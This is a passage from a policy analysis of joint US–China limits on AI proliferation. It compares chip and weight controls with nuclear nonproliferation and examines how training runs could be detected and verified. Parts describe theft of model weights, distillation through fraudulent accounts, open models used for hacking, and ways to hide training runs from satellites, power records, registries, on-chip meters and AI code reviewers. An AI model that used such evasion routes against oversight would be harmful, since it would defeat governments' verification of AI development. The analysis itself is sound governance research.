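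In 2024, Belfield reported that smuggling was relatively small according to most assessments. In 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. For comparison, Nvidia said that the four largest American cloud companies bought 1.3 million chips of its main model family that year.

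One of the largest known leaks came through contract manufacturing rather than the smuggling of finished chips. TSMC made processor parts for a Chinese company called Sophgo, and in 2024 investigators found matching parts inside Huawei's AI chips. Analysts later estimated that TSMC had made more than two million of these parts. TSMC stopped the deliveries, but by then Huawei had enough parts for about a million of its most powerful chips. A factory that follows the rules can still supply a forbidden customer if it doesn't know who is really placing the order.

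Leaks of this size matter less for China, which already has a large legal and domestic supply of chips, than they would for a smaller country. The hypothetical frontier model described earlier needed about 26,000 chips for 100 days, so 140,000 leaked chips would be enough for five such training runs at once. A third state with no other source could train one such model with less than a fifth of them.

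A smaller country would also find smuggling harder than China does, though. Smugglers to China serve hundreds of buyers, many of whom want only a few servers. A hold-out would need thousands of servers in one place, along with the power to run them, whereas the material for a bomb would fit in a suitcase. Chip controls can therefore still work with more small leaks than nuclear controls could, provided the governments enforcing them notice when a buyer starts to accumulate chips.

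### South Korea and Taiwan as enforcers

In the 1970s Washington stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programs, partly by persuading other countries not to sell to them. Limits on AI chips would require South Korea and Taiwan to refuse sales themselves. Both still depend on the United States for protection, but the United States now also depends on them. If Washington cut TSMC off from American equipment, Nvidia and nearly every American AI developer would be among the first hurt.

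That gives both governments more room to bargain. South Korea, an essential supplier of memory, could demand an exception like the one Japan got for reprocessing, and keep training its own advanced models while helping to restrict other countries. The nuclear suppliers made similar allowances for countries that already had enrichment or reprocessing plants. But each exemption would make the limits harder to justify to countries that didn't get one.

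Taiwan's position is more awkward, because China claims the island and would oppose any agreement that treated it as a state. After Taiwan lost its United Nations seat, IAEA inspectors continued to visit its nuclear plants under an arrangement that involved the United States and did not recognize Taiwan as a state. Washington could bring TSMC into an AI agreement through a similar arrangement.

But Taiwan, which was then a place to inspect, would now run the factories on which the arrangement depended. The Cairo Review warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough with chips made there. A war there could destroy the factories and leave neither great power in control of the chip supply.

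## How fast AI software spreads

Even complete control of the chip factories would not determine who can use advanced AI, because a finished model is a file that can be copied. Nuclear know-how also spread quickly. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, describes how Soviet spying undermined the Manhattan Project's secrecy. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years.

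A bomb design is useless without fissile material. The Soviet Union took four years to test a bomb whose plans it already had, largely because it first had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium. A country that obtains an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run them, and it can use chips it bought for other purposes.

### Release, theft, distillation and published methods

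The simplest way to get a capable model is to download an open-weight one, which its developer lets anyone do. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights that ranked among the top three on one index of model performance, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). When compressed to four bits per weight, a common practice, the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so a couple of servers can run it.

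A recipient can also build on the file. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten based what was then Japan's largest model on DeepSeek's weights, with some government funding, and that Singapore's flagship model is built on Alibaba's Qwen. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many Chinese companies likewise started from the open models of an American company, Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

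If the developer keeps the weights private, someone can still steal them, but the thief has to get a very large file out of the company's network unnoticed. The two-terabyte file of the imaginary model described earlier would take about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit a second. If the company caps outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, copying takes more than two weeks, which gives its security staff a chance to intervene. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025.

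The best-known leaks of model weights came from people who had permission to use them. In 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted it online. The following year an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked an older Mistral model. A government that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet, so the public record may understate the number of such thefts.

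Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so it doesn't require a copy of the other model's file. A developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, throws out the poor answers, and trains its own model to predict the rest. This lets it skip much of the trial and error that produced the strong model. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. The company reported that this worked better than putting a small model through R1's own training process.

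Anyone who can open an account with an AI company can try to distill its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. AI companies can close suspicious accounts, but questions asked for distillation can look much like those of ordinary customers.

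The copy is also incomplete, since the new model learns only what the answers contain. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is much weaker than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. This explanation is only conjecture, but it would make sense if the American companies block answers on the subject.

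Finally, a country can train its own model using methods that others have published or leaked. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which still work takes far more computing power. When a leading company publishes its methods, as DeepSeek has done in some detail, its followers can skip most of that testing.

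### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch compared the models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one score. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

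The researchers tested whether a model's lead was significant by recalculating the scores many times from random samples of the test results. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, they counted it as having caught up. This standard is generous to open models. When the researchers required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag grew to six months.

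Even six months may be too short. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because developers tune these models more aggressively to public tests. Leading American companies also sometimes hold back their most capable models, so the comparison omits them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that applies to Epoch's index, the real lag is closer to eight months, or a year by the stricter standard.

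The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking ability alone. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier.

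AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. One requires a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks lack the active defenders a real attacker would face.

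Newer results, most of them summarized on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, are at the upper end of that range:

| What the test covers | Published | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
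| Reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking ability (Epoch) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These tests differ too much to show whether the lag is growing. The lag also varies with the task. AISI and its American counterpart examined Kimi K3 in July and found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), where models use reports about attackers to write rules for detecting attacks, the best open and closed models performed almost equally well at every stage.

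By any of these figures, AI spreads far faster than the bomb did. Britain first tested a nuclear weapon seven years after the United States did, and France 15 years after. After Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI, the wait for the first session was as long as Epoch's estimate of the lag.

### The falling cost of a given capability

Suppose that the two governments stopped every release, theft and distillation. A country with too few chips to match the frontier could still reach today's level later, because better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result. If that amount falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years training takes

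$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,t}},$$

where $C_0$ is the compute it takes today.

Estimates of $g$, the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year, vary a lot. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image-recognition model had halved every 16 months, which makes $g$ about 1.7. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for language models halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That puts $g$ at about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that $g$ had reached about 4.

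The imaginary frontier model described earlier needed about 26,000 chips for 100 days. The next table gives the number of chips, of the same type and for the same 100 days, that would produce an equally capable model later:

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 15,500 | 5,500 | 1,900 |
| 2.8 | 9,300 | 1,200 | 150 |
| 4 | 6,500 | 410 | 25 |

At the highest estimate, three or four servers could do the job after five years, while at the lowest it would still take a substantial data center. The lower hardware requirements may be too optimistic for a small developer. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A method that saves a lot of compute in a huge training run may save much less in a modest one.

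The compute needed to train actual models has sometimes fallen even faster than this. By Epoch's estimates, training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Three months later, DeepSeek released a version of R1 that scored about the same on Epoch's index and had taken $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly an eighth as much. Even at Amodei's rate, general progress would have cut the requirement by less than a third in three months. The rest of the drop could reflect DeepSeek's efficient design, distillation or errors in the estimates, and R1 may also be worse at things the index doesn't measure.

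Denying a country chips therefore delays it in reaching the frontier, but doesn't keep any particular capability scarce for long. A state without chips in 2026 can expect the same level of AI to need far fewer of them by 2031, even if nobody helps it. By contrast, a state that had no highly enriched uranium or plutonium in 1970 was no closer to a bomb in 1975 unless it had found a supplier or built a plant.

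### What still takes a lot of chips

The best reply is that having a model matters less than being able to use it on a large scale. Running 10,000 copies of the imaginary one-trillion-weight model at once, each producing 50 tokens a second, would take about $10^{18}$ operations a second, or some 2,500 chips running at the speed assumed for training. The real number would be higher, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A country with two servers could have the same file but couldn't run enough copies to use it across its economy, laboratories or armed forces.

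Chips also affect the quality of a model's work. Models can often solve harder problems when they have more time to reason, and users with little hardware have to use smaller models. *NIBench* (2026) compared 19 models on 56 tasks in the analysis of brain scans. All eight open-weight models ran on local hardware, and the best of them, with 122 billion weights, was far smaller than Kimi K3. With detailed instructions, the best closed model scored 0.99 out of 1 and the best open one 0.85. Without them, the scores fell to 0.95 and 0.66. Using a small model is therefore a greater disadvantage for someone who needs it to work out the method.

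Training the next frontier model without chips is even harder. A country that only downloads other people's models stays behind the makers, and would fall further behind if they stopped publishing.

But many dangerous uses need very little compute. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models in the comparison. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. That month the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

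Chip controls can limit what a state does with AI, but they do little to stop a small group with a good model and a few servers. The fears that Washington and Beijing share are mostly about small groups and accidents, so controlling model weights matters more for those fears than controlling chips.

Open-weight models are easy to copy, but few companies make good ones, so limiting their spread may be less difficult than it seems. According to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Chinese developers provide nearly all the up-to-date ones. If Beijing told them to stop releasing models, third countries would lose most of their supply of new ones, though they would keep the copies they already had.

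### Policies on open release in Washington and Beijing

Joint limits would require both governments to restrain their own companies first. The United States has mainly restrained companies' closed models. The Biden administration's abandoned chip rule would also have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, but it exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open releases.

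In June 2026 the Commerce Department put controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking abilities, then lifted the controls within weeks, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). A White House framework that followed in August lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release.

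Washington's debate about open weights has mostly been about whether to restrict Americans' access to Chinese models, as Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes. Such a ban might protect American users and companies, but people in every other country could still download them.

China has more to lose than the United States from limits on open release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, attribute China's support for open weights to a shortage of compute. Leading Chinese AI founders say this shortage leaves the country about two years behind the United States. A company that doesn't have enough chips to serve millions of foreign customers can let them run its model on their own chips. Open release has also won Chinese companies users in countries allied with the United States. By the summer of 2026, however, Cheung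 and Wang saw Beijing moving toward a tiered system, in which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

On October 16 the Chinese government published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 technologies that would be banned from export and 26 that would need a license. The bans would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. While officials considered public comments, exporters had to register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance, which ChinaTalk calls unprecedented for a draft.

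According to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), China's draft controls set thresholds for large models of $10^{26}$ FLOP of compute, two trillion weights or a place in the world's top ten on certain rankings. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold. The compute threshold would cover few of the Chinese models released so far, since Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro used about a tenth of that amount. The rankings could matter more, because they would cover a small model trained with little compute if it performed well enough.

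The draft also has large exceptions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that it does not cover open-source technology already in the public domain and that it promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licenses, for other open-source exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through the developers' own servers. That access would also let them keep distilling the models. Catherine Thorbecke's column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* concludes that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply but is not doing so. If Beijing licenses these releases automatically, it could later begin refusing some of them without writing a new law.

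Chinese companies have already become more cautious. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot had weakened the hacking abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship model without the weights. Alibaba's choice may not reflect government influence, because the company had also kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons.

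Both governments have treated models that are good at hacking as something to keep from foreigners, but neither has asked the other to do the same. China would give up more under a joint ban on open release, because that is its main way of competing abroad, while the leading American companies already keep their best models closed. Both countries would also need France's help, because the French company Mistral publishes its models' weights too. In the CTI-REALM comparison, Mistral's newest large model matched the best American and Chinese models on one of the stages.

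## Whether a forbidden program can be seen

Washington and Beijing could enforce limits on other countries' AI only if they could detect violations. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with nuclear programs and solved part of it together in August 1977.

### The Kalahari test site

South Africa had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it kept international inspectors out of its small enrichment plant. By the summer of 1977 it had dug two shafts in the Kalahari Desert for an underground nuclear test. In the traditional account, which Bidgood and Potter describe in *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, a Soviet satellite discovered the site when it passed over on July 3 and 4. Bidgood and Potter think Moscow also had a spy in South Africa and probably risked exposing him by sharing what it knew.

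On August 6 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Carter about the site. He asked for "energetic efforts" to keep South Africa from getting the bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Moscow sent similar warnings to Britain, France and West Germany.

The news surprised American officials. On August 8 Warren Christopher, the acting secretary of state, told Carter in *South African Nuclear Development* (1977) that the United States had "no evidence" of such a site, built or planned. But an American satellite had photographed it on July 4. Bidgood and Potter could not establish when analysts first studied the pictures, which may have gone unexamined for a month. Christopher's draft reply to Brezhnev, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977), asked for the site's coordinates, size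 and layout. The State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977) records that by August 14 the United States had told the French foreign minister that American intelligence confirmed a facility with many features of a test site.

In *The South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), State Department official Philip Farley drew up a plan for the United States and France, South Africa's main nuclear suppliers, to ask to inspect the suspected test site within days. If South Africa refused, Washington would end all nuclear cooperation with it. Farley thought South Africa very unlikely to let inspectors confirm that it had a test site, so he was also willing to let it dismantle the site without admitting its purpose.

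Washington settled for asking South Africa to promise that it had no nuclear explosives and would not develop any, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that it would never test one. Washington told its diplomats to accept South Africa's word "at this time", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts*. They were in a hurry because they expected demands for much harsher measures at a conference against apartheid that was about to open in Lagos. Washington also consulted Britain, France, West Germany and Israel so that they would approach South Africa in the same way.

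The Soviet Union had no diplomatic relations with South Africa, so it left direct pressure to the West. The Soviet press accused the United States and its allies of helping the South African program, but Soviet diplomats were more restrained. American ambassador James Leonard called the Soviet foreign minister's remarks at the United Nations "careful and moderate".

Carter announced South Africa's promises on August 23 in *The President's News Conference* (1977), but his own intelligence agencies did not believe them. An assessment dated the day before, published by the National Security Archive (1977), concluded that South Africa planned to go through every stage of a weapons program, including a test, and that nothing foreseeable would make it stop. A week later, South African minister Owen Horwood said that if his country wanted to do other things with its nuclear potential, it would "jolly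 well do so", The Press (1977) reported.

South Africa never used the shafts for a test, but it went on to build six bombs with uranium from its enrichment plant, using a design simple enough to work without testing. The superpowers had therefore stopped only the part of the program that a satellite could photograph. American officials had known about the enrichment plant for years, but they couldn't see what it was producing. History News Network's *Apartheid Regime's Nuclear Weapons Program Eluded Outside Investigators* summarizes declassified records in which American intelligence never got past the secrecy around the program.

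### What nuclear detection missed

Two years later, the superpowers' instruments could not establish even whether anyone had set off a bomb. On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash near the South Atlantic, the kind produced by a nuclear explosion in the air. Expert panels disagreed about whether it was a test, and the National Security Archive's *Vela Incident* (2016) shows how long the dispute has lasted. Suspicion fell on Israel and South Africa. In 1977, Washington had asked the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, whether the two countries were cooperating on nuclear weapons. Begin denied it but avoided questions about other nuclear dealings, and Carter decided not to push the issue for the time being.

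American intelligence failed in a different way with Israel's own program. Spy planes photographed the construction of the reactor at Dimona in 1958, but officials did not work out what it was until late 1960. American scientists then visited about once a year for much of the 1960s. They saw the reactor but not the underground plant elsewhere on the site, where Israel separated plutonium. A former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave photographs of that plant to a British newspaper in 1986.

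Iraq had accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared. Meanwhile it secretly enriched uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient, and few analysts were looking for it. The inspectors learned how large the program was only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, partly from a defector. The IAEA later gained the right to visit more places and to wipe surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium, which can reveal enrichment even after the operators have cleaned up.

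Centrifuge plants are the hardest to find. A plant that could make enough uranium for one bomb a year might draw around 100 kilowatts, about as much as 80 American homes, and would fit in an ordinary industrial building. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges in a building that satellites had photographed many times.

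The nuclear precedent sets a lower standard for detection than it may seem. The superpowers often learned of a nuclear weapons program late, and often from people rather than instruments. They usually still had time to apply pressure, because building a bomb took years.

### How large a training run looks

A government that limits AI may want to detect the training of a powerful model or the military use of one. Training is easier to see because it takes so many chips. The number needed is

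$$n = \frac{C}{s \times t},$$

where $C$ is the compute for the whole training run, $s$ the operations that one chip sustains each second, and $t$ the length of the run in seconds.

A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, slightly larger than that of the hypothetical model described earlier, would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days if each chip sustained $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. Each chip draws perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, so the data center would need about 45 megawatts.

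Better methods shrink these numbers. Suppose the compute needed for the same result falls to a third each year, near the middle of the published estimates. A developer can also use fewer chips and wait longer:

| When training starts | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Chips for a one-year run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 32,000 | 45 MW | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| In 2 years | 3,600 | 5 MW | 880 | 1.2 MW |
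| In 4 years | 400 | 0.6 MW | 100 | 0.14 MW |

A developer who waited four years could therefore train a model as capable as today's frontier models with about as much power as a small centrifuge plant uses. By then the model would be far behind the frontier, so it would be harmless to the United States and China if they only want to stay ahead. But if they fear that such a model could help someone make a pathogen, it would be just as dangerous then as now.

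### Satellites, power records and chip registries

Each of the main ways to find a large training run works less well as the run gets smaller:

| Method | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 3,600 chips, 5 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Show the buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substation, but not what the computers do | Show little, since the chips would fit in a warehouse or part of an existing data center |
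| Power records | Reveal a very large customer, as demanding as a town of some 37,000 American homes | Reveal a customer like many factories |
| Chip registry | Would miss about 4,000 eight-chip servers only if it were badly incomplete | Could miss about 450 servers bought secondhand or from smugglers |

Satellites can also look for heat. Ansari lists infrared imaging among the ways to find undeclared data centers, along with roughly estimating a site's computing from its electricity use. But climate models, drug simulations and financial calculations also use power and give off heat. A 45-megawatt data center would be hard to build secretly, but a forbidden run could be hidden more easily in a declared one, because many commercial data centers are at least that large.

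Telling the two apart requires looking at how the computers behave. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents, how they are connected and how much power they draw. Ansari reports that software trained on such records recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari knows of no published false-alarm rate for detection by power use, but if the software wrongly flagged 5 percent of 2,000 innocent data centers, inspectors would have 100 false alarms to investigate while looking for perhaps one real violation. The customers in those trials also weren't trying to fool anyone, and Ansari knows of no systematic test in which a developer disguised its training as other work.

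A registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is an advocacy proposal for a system that could halt the training of dangerous models. The system would track chips from the factory onward and check their location after sale. A registry is probably the best way to detect the smaller run, since 3,600 chips are still a large purchase. Its weakness is the chips sold before it began. The middle estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is almost 40 times what the smaller run would need.

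Governments also have to choose the size at which a training run or data center must be reported. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered computing clusters rated at more than $10^{20}$ operations a second. A chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second has a rated maximum of about $10^{15}$, so all 32,000 chips would have reached less than a third of that threshold. The order also required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP, but it relied on them to report honestly.

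Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the threshold whenever a developer reaches a given level of performance with less compute. In the example, the threshold would have to fall from $10^{26}$ to about $10^{25}$ FLOP in two years. Regulators of domestic AI, however, are under pressure to raise their thresholds. The European Union applies extra rules above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise that to $10^{26}$ because so many models now exceed it. If a limit on third states kept falling to track a fixed level of capability, it would soon cover many ordinary companies, and each would give a government a reason to object.

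None of these detection methods works on a small enough cluster. Scher considers a cluster equivalent to fewer than eight H100 chips "effectively undetectable", although researchers have made important advances on clusters that small. A country can also avoid a large training run by copying a finished model.

### The arms control dead zone

Detecting the military use of a model is harder. Vaynman and Volpe explained why in a 2023 article, *Dual Use Deception*, and applied the argument to AI in their 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues. They compare technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Integration is how deeply the technology is built into a country's armed forces and civilian economy.

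If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors must look closely to catch a violation. If the technology is also deeply integrated, a close look exposes a great deal unrelated to the violation. Either property alone is manageable, but when both are present, any inspection thorough enough to be useful reveals too much for a government to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

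| Technology | Telling military from civilian use | What a close inspection reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and ships | Usually easy from outside | Little, because inspectors seldom need one |
| Nuclear technology | Possible with access to dedicated plants | Little about the rest of the armed forces |
| Space systems | Hard, and harder over time | Much, because many other systems rely on them |
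| Cyber capabilities | Very hard | Much, because the same tools serve defense and attack |
| AI models | Very hard | Algorithms, training data and how the armed forces use them |

A model that a country trains to plan supermarket deliveries could also plan the supply of an invasion. To rule out military use, inspectors would want to see the model's training data, its code and a list of everyone who uses it. They would learn a company's secrets even if the country had done nothing wrong, and if the army did use the model, they would also learn how its supply system works. Inspectors at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learn almost nothing about the country's tanks.

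Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to push other weapons toward the dead zone too. A warship is recognizable partly because it has to house a crew. A self-steering cargo ship could carry hidden missiles without looking any different. The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh showed how quickly commercial products, in this case civilian drones and their parts, can become weapons.

But how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian technology also depends on how governments choose to build it. In the 1960s the superpowers used similar rockets and launch sites for nuclear missiles and satellites. By the 1970s they had put many of their missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space agencies kept launching large liquid-fueled rockets from above ground to carry heavier payloads. Nobody made these choices to help inspectors, but they made it possible to tell the two apart in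 satellite images. Vaynman and Volpe hope that governments will deliberately make military AI easier to distinguish, for instance by running it on separate hardware. That would help only with countries that want others to recognize their weapons, since a country that wants to hide them would have no reason to cooperate.

Their argument is strongest for an agreement in which the United States and China inspect each other. It is weaker for joint limits on third states, because neither power would have to open its own laboratories. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly required inspections of non-nuclear states but not of the nuclear powers. A third state might accept some loss of secrecy in return for chips, as other states did in return for reactors.

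Resentment would still be a problem. In the 1960s West German companies feared that nuclear inspectors would pass their trade secrets to foreign competitors, even though the inspectors saw only nuclear plants. French or South Korean AI companies would have more to fear, because the two countries behind the inspections are home to all their strongest competitors. If resentment kept many countries from complying willingly, Washington and Beijing would face more holdouts than they could coerce.

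### Checking the hardware

The best answer to the dead zone is to inspect chips rather than models. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that uses thousands of specialized chips could become about as manageable as the problems nuclear inspectors have dealt with. The preparation would include developing ways to check hardware without revealing secrets and setting up a partial inspection system that governments could quickly expand later.

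Inspectors can check compliance with a rule about the size of training runs without knowing what a model is for, because the rule applies to civilian and military models alike. They need to know how many operations the chips performed. Similarly, inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty account for uranium and plutonium without having to judge a government's intentions.

Ansari describes several designs for chips that count their own operations. One would scatter thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. When that runs out, the chip stops until its owner obtains a new license. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than one percent of a leading chip. Another design would seal the chip in a case with a separate guard processor to monitor everything that goes in or out. The cheapest option is to use the performance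 counters already in Nvidia's H100 chips. Ansari thinks these would be the easiest to cheat, since Nvidia built them to help find faults, not to resist a government that controls the machine.

Inspectors might also check a developer's account of its training. The developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals and hand over a short digital fingerprint of each copy. Inspectors would pick one interval at random, repeat that part of the training on a secure computer, and see whether the result matched the fingerprint from the end of the interval. If the computer stayed at the developer's site and reported only whether they matched, the inspectors would not need to take away the weights or the data. Scher suggests a similar arrangement for research, in which an AI system reads a company's code and reports only possible violations.

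Safeguards on AI hardware do not have to be perfect. A thief could break the seals that IAEA inspectors put on containers of nuclear material, but could not easily repair them without leaving a trace. Ansari argues that AI hardware should meet the same standard, so that inspectors can tell when someone has interfered with it.

But the methods an international agreement would need most are the least developed. Ansari cites a judgment that no working prototype of an on-chip control exists. He also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years to deploy it widely, or five and a half to eight years in total. At the rate assumed above, the 32,000-chip run would by then need fewer than 80 chips. Metering could still detect the frontier runs of the 2030s, but it would come too late to keep today's capabilities scarce.

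Proponents also have not yet shown that inspectors could find undeclared chips. A meter on every new Nvidia chip would not cover the millions already sold, or chips that another country made without meters. Automated code review poses a further difficulty, according to Scher, because inspectors would have to be sure that they were seeing all the code and that nobody had tricked the AI system reading it.

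Even a complete count of operations would not show what a model is used for. A government could train a model within the limit, declare every chip, and then let its army use the model. Hardware checks therefore solve much of the problem of detecting training but leave military use about as hidden as Vaynman and Volpe say it is. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because one is mostly discussing training and the other military use.

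### People, time and hidden help

Because people revealed so many secret nuclear programs, Scher puts whistleblowers first among 28 ways to verify limits on AI research. Governments could offer whistleblowers money, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for reports of financial crimes, and asylum for themselves and their families. The commission has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice when a group of them stops publishing or moves to the same city. Monitoring researchers this way will become less effective as AI systems do more of the research.

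Inspectors would also need a right to follow up a tip. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and that country can't refuse. But no government has ever used this right, so it is an uncertain model for AI.

The two powers would have less time to act on a tip than they had in 1977. Fifty days passed between the first American photograph of the Kalahari site and Carter's announcement, by which time a 90-day training run would be more than half finished. A developer can also copy a finished model to another country in hours, whereas South Africa could not move its test shafts. The construction of a data center would give earlier warning of a large run, but the governments might not learn of a small run in an existing building until the model appeared.

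Each power would also want to know that the other wasn't secretly helping the country they were both pressuring. In the nuclear case, such help meant reactors, engineers and shipments of equipment, which intelligence services had some chance of noticing. In AI, it could mean thousands of chips, which a registry might expose, or just a file containing the weights of a leading model. If Beijing or Washington gave that country the weights, the other might never find out, and both would know this before they agreed to anything.

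## What it changes that China is itself a target

China has a more basic reason to refuse joint limits than the fear that Washington might cheat. The United States already runs a large system of controls on AI hardware, and it built that system mainly to slow China down. The case against cooperation then looks simple:

1. The AI controls that exist are there largely to hold China back.
2. A state will not help to enforce a system that holds it back.
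3. China will therefore not help the United States to limit AI in third states.

The controls clearly target mainly China. In September 2022, three weeks before the main chip rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The Cairo Review traces the policy to people who wanted to control computing power to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI, and argues that their concern narrowed to China around 2021 and 2022.

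The claim that a target never helps is weaker, because the Soviet Union was a target too.

### CoCom and the Soviet Union

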